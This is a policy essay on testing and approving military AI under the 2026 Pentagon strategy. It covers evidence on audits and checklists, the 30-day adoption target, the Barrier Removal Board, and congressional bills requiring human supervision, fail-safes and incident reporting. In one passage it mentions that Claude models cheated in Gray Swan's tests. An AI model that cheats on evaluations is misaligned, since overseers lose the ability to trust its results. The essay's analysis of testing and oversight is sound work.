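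The best evidence for audits comes from ordinary workplaces. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that weren't picked. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. But the inspectors could check for known features of safe equipment, such as ladders and machine guards, and inspectors of neural networks have no comparable list.

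Paperwork has a more mixed record. When eight hospitals introduced a checklist for operations, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, according to *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009). After Ontario told its hospitals to use such checklists, the rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance (Urbach and colleagues, 2014, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*). The Ontario hospitals had less room to improve. Staff may also have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked, and the same could happen with any AI form that a busy programme office has to fill in.

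Hazard analysis methods also have some support. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as broken parts. For the supply vehicle, an analyst would ask when it is dangerous to brake, to fail to brake, or to brake too late, and then look for causes of each. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) reports that STPA found the same accident scenarios as older methods and many more, often involving software. In some comparisons, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts hadn't been told about. However, Leveson invented the method, and finding more scenarios doesn't necessarily reduce accidents. STPA can still help analysts identify hazards such as the person behind the container with little effort.

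There is very little evidence on how well these measures work for AI itself. Kroll and Berzins found no good evidence that risk frameworks improve outcomes, and later research has mostly measured whether people comply. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. New York City requires audits of some AI hiring tools but leaves employers a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Neither study shows whether the documents made anyone safer.

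This is a better reason to measure the effect of safety rules than to drop them. The Californian result suggests that independent checks can work when inspectors know what to look for.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The US military is now trying to adopt AI much faster. In its strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Besides setting the 30-day target for new models, the department created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

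MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 are the Pentagon's own rules, so the board can apparently waive much of both. Congress put one check on this in the 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about waivers of Directive 3000.09 and explain them, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

There is a safety argument for approving new systems quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, so a unit that had to keep the older model would have a less trustworthy assistant. Soldiers can also die because a better warning system is still awaiting approval. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but agree that many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago.

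Whether speed pays depends on what testing would find. Suppose the current model gets 4 percent of supply plans wrong. Its replacement will probably get 2 percent wrong, but has a one in ten chance of a hidden fault that raises this to 30 percent. If the army switches without testing, the expected error rate is

$$0.9\times2\%+0.1\times30\%=4.8\%$$

which is worse than not switching. If a month of tests would reliably reveal the fault, the army could keep the old model in that one case, and the expected rate after the month would be 2.2 percent. With a one in a hundred chance of the fault, switching at once gives about 2.3 percent, and the tests are hardly worth the wait.

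Whether a 30-day target is reasonable also depends on the harm a mistake can do. The target seems fine for office assistants, since a bad first draft of a memo wastes a few minutes. MIL-STD-882E already separates such uses from software that can kill people, but the strategy applies its target to the latest models generally. The strategy requires measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, but not of accidents or errors.

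Kane and Chaudhry point out that in May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. It also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects. They argue that operators will avoid models whose weaknesses nobody has identified, which would defeat the purpose of adopting them quickly.

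### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf and Myers West think the problem starts with how AI companies use the word "safety". The companies often mean that a model does what its developers intend, rather than that the risk of harm is tolerable. They also cite a race with rivals to justify accepting more risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that if the military adopts this looser meaning, it will field inaccurate systems that are easy to attack, weakening the defence that the race was supposed to strengthen.

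The January strategy fits this description quite well. It gives no severity or probability for "imperfect alignment", so no official can accept it as a specific risk in the way MIL-STD-882E requires. An officer can weigh a 1 in 7,700 chance of killing someone against the lives an uncrewed vehicle would save, but cannot make that comparison for "imperfect alignment" without those figures.

Their argument is weaker as a forecast, because it doesn't show how often hastily adopted systems will fail, or that these failures will do more damage than an enemy with better equipment would. But the department could answer those questions only by measuring failures, so the uncertainty is a reason to improve testing and reporting.

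### The June memorandum and the bills in Congress

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It makes assurance one of four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but not safety. Those qualities overlap with safety but do not guarantee it. For example, a vehicle can reliably follow a dangerous route.

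Kane and Chaudhry say that the memorandum requires new models within a month. The memorandum asks for rapid adoption "without delay", but the one-month deadline comes from the January strategy. They also complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. That is mostly fair, although it does give the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but the new version, due in early September, does not seem to have appeared.

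The Senate Armed Services Committee responded within days by putting a framework for AI and autonomous weapons into its draft of the 2027 defence bill (Liang, 2026). The framework is based largely on a proposal by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and record how they chose their targets. It would also forbid AI from making nuclear launch decisions. The Coons bill would make it policy to maximise the use of AI and autonomy under continuous human oversight (U.S. Senate, 2026).

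The framework's most important change may be to write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law, because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive a law. The framework would also make DOT&E responsible for checking that these weapons work against enemies who adapt. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two thirds, so without more money the office might do little of this checking.

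The Senate and House drafts both included plans for reporting AI failures. The Senate plan would collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, which is valuable because near misses are more common and so reveal patterns sooner. Under the House plan, reportable incidents include any event in which an AI system operates outside its approved limits or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. The House draft otherwise left more to the Pentagon. Section titles published by the House Armed Services Committee show that it included an update of the autonomy policy and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

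The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The House published its own version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes regional test hubs and a shared repository for testing, which could ease the shortage of facilities. It also includes changes to an alternative, streamlined testing route for selected programmes.
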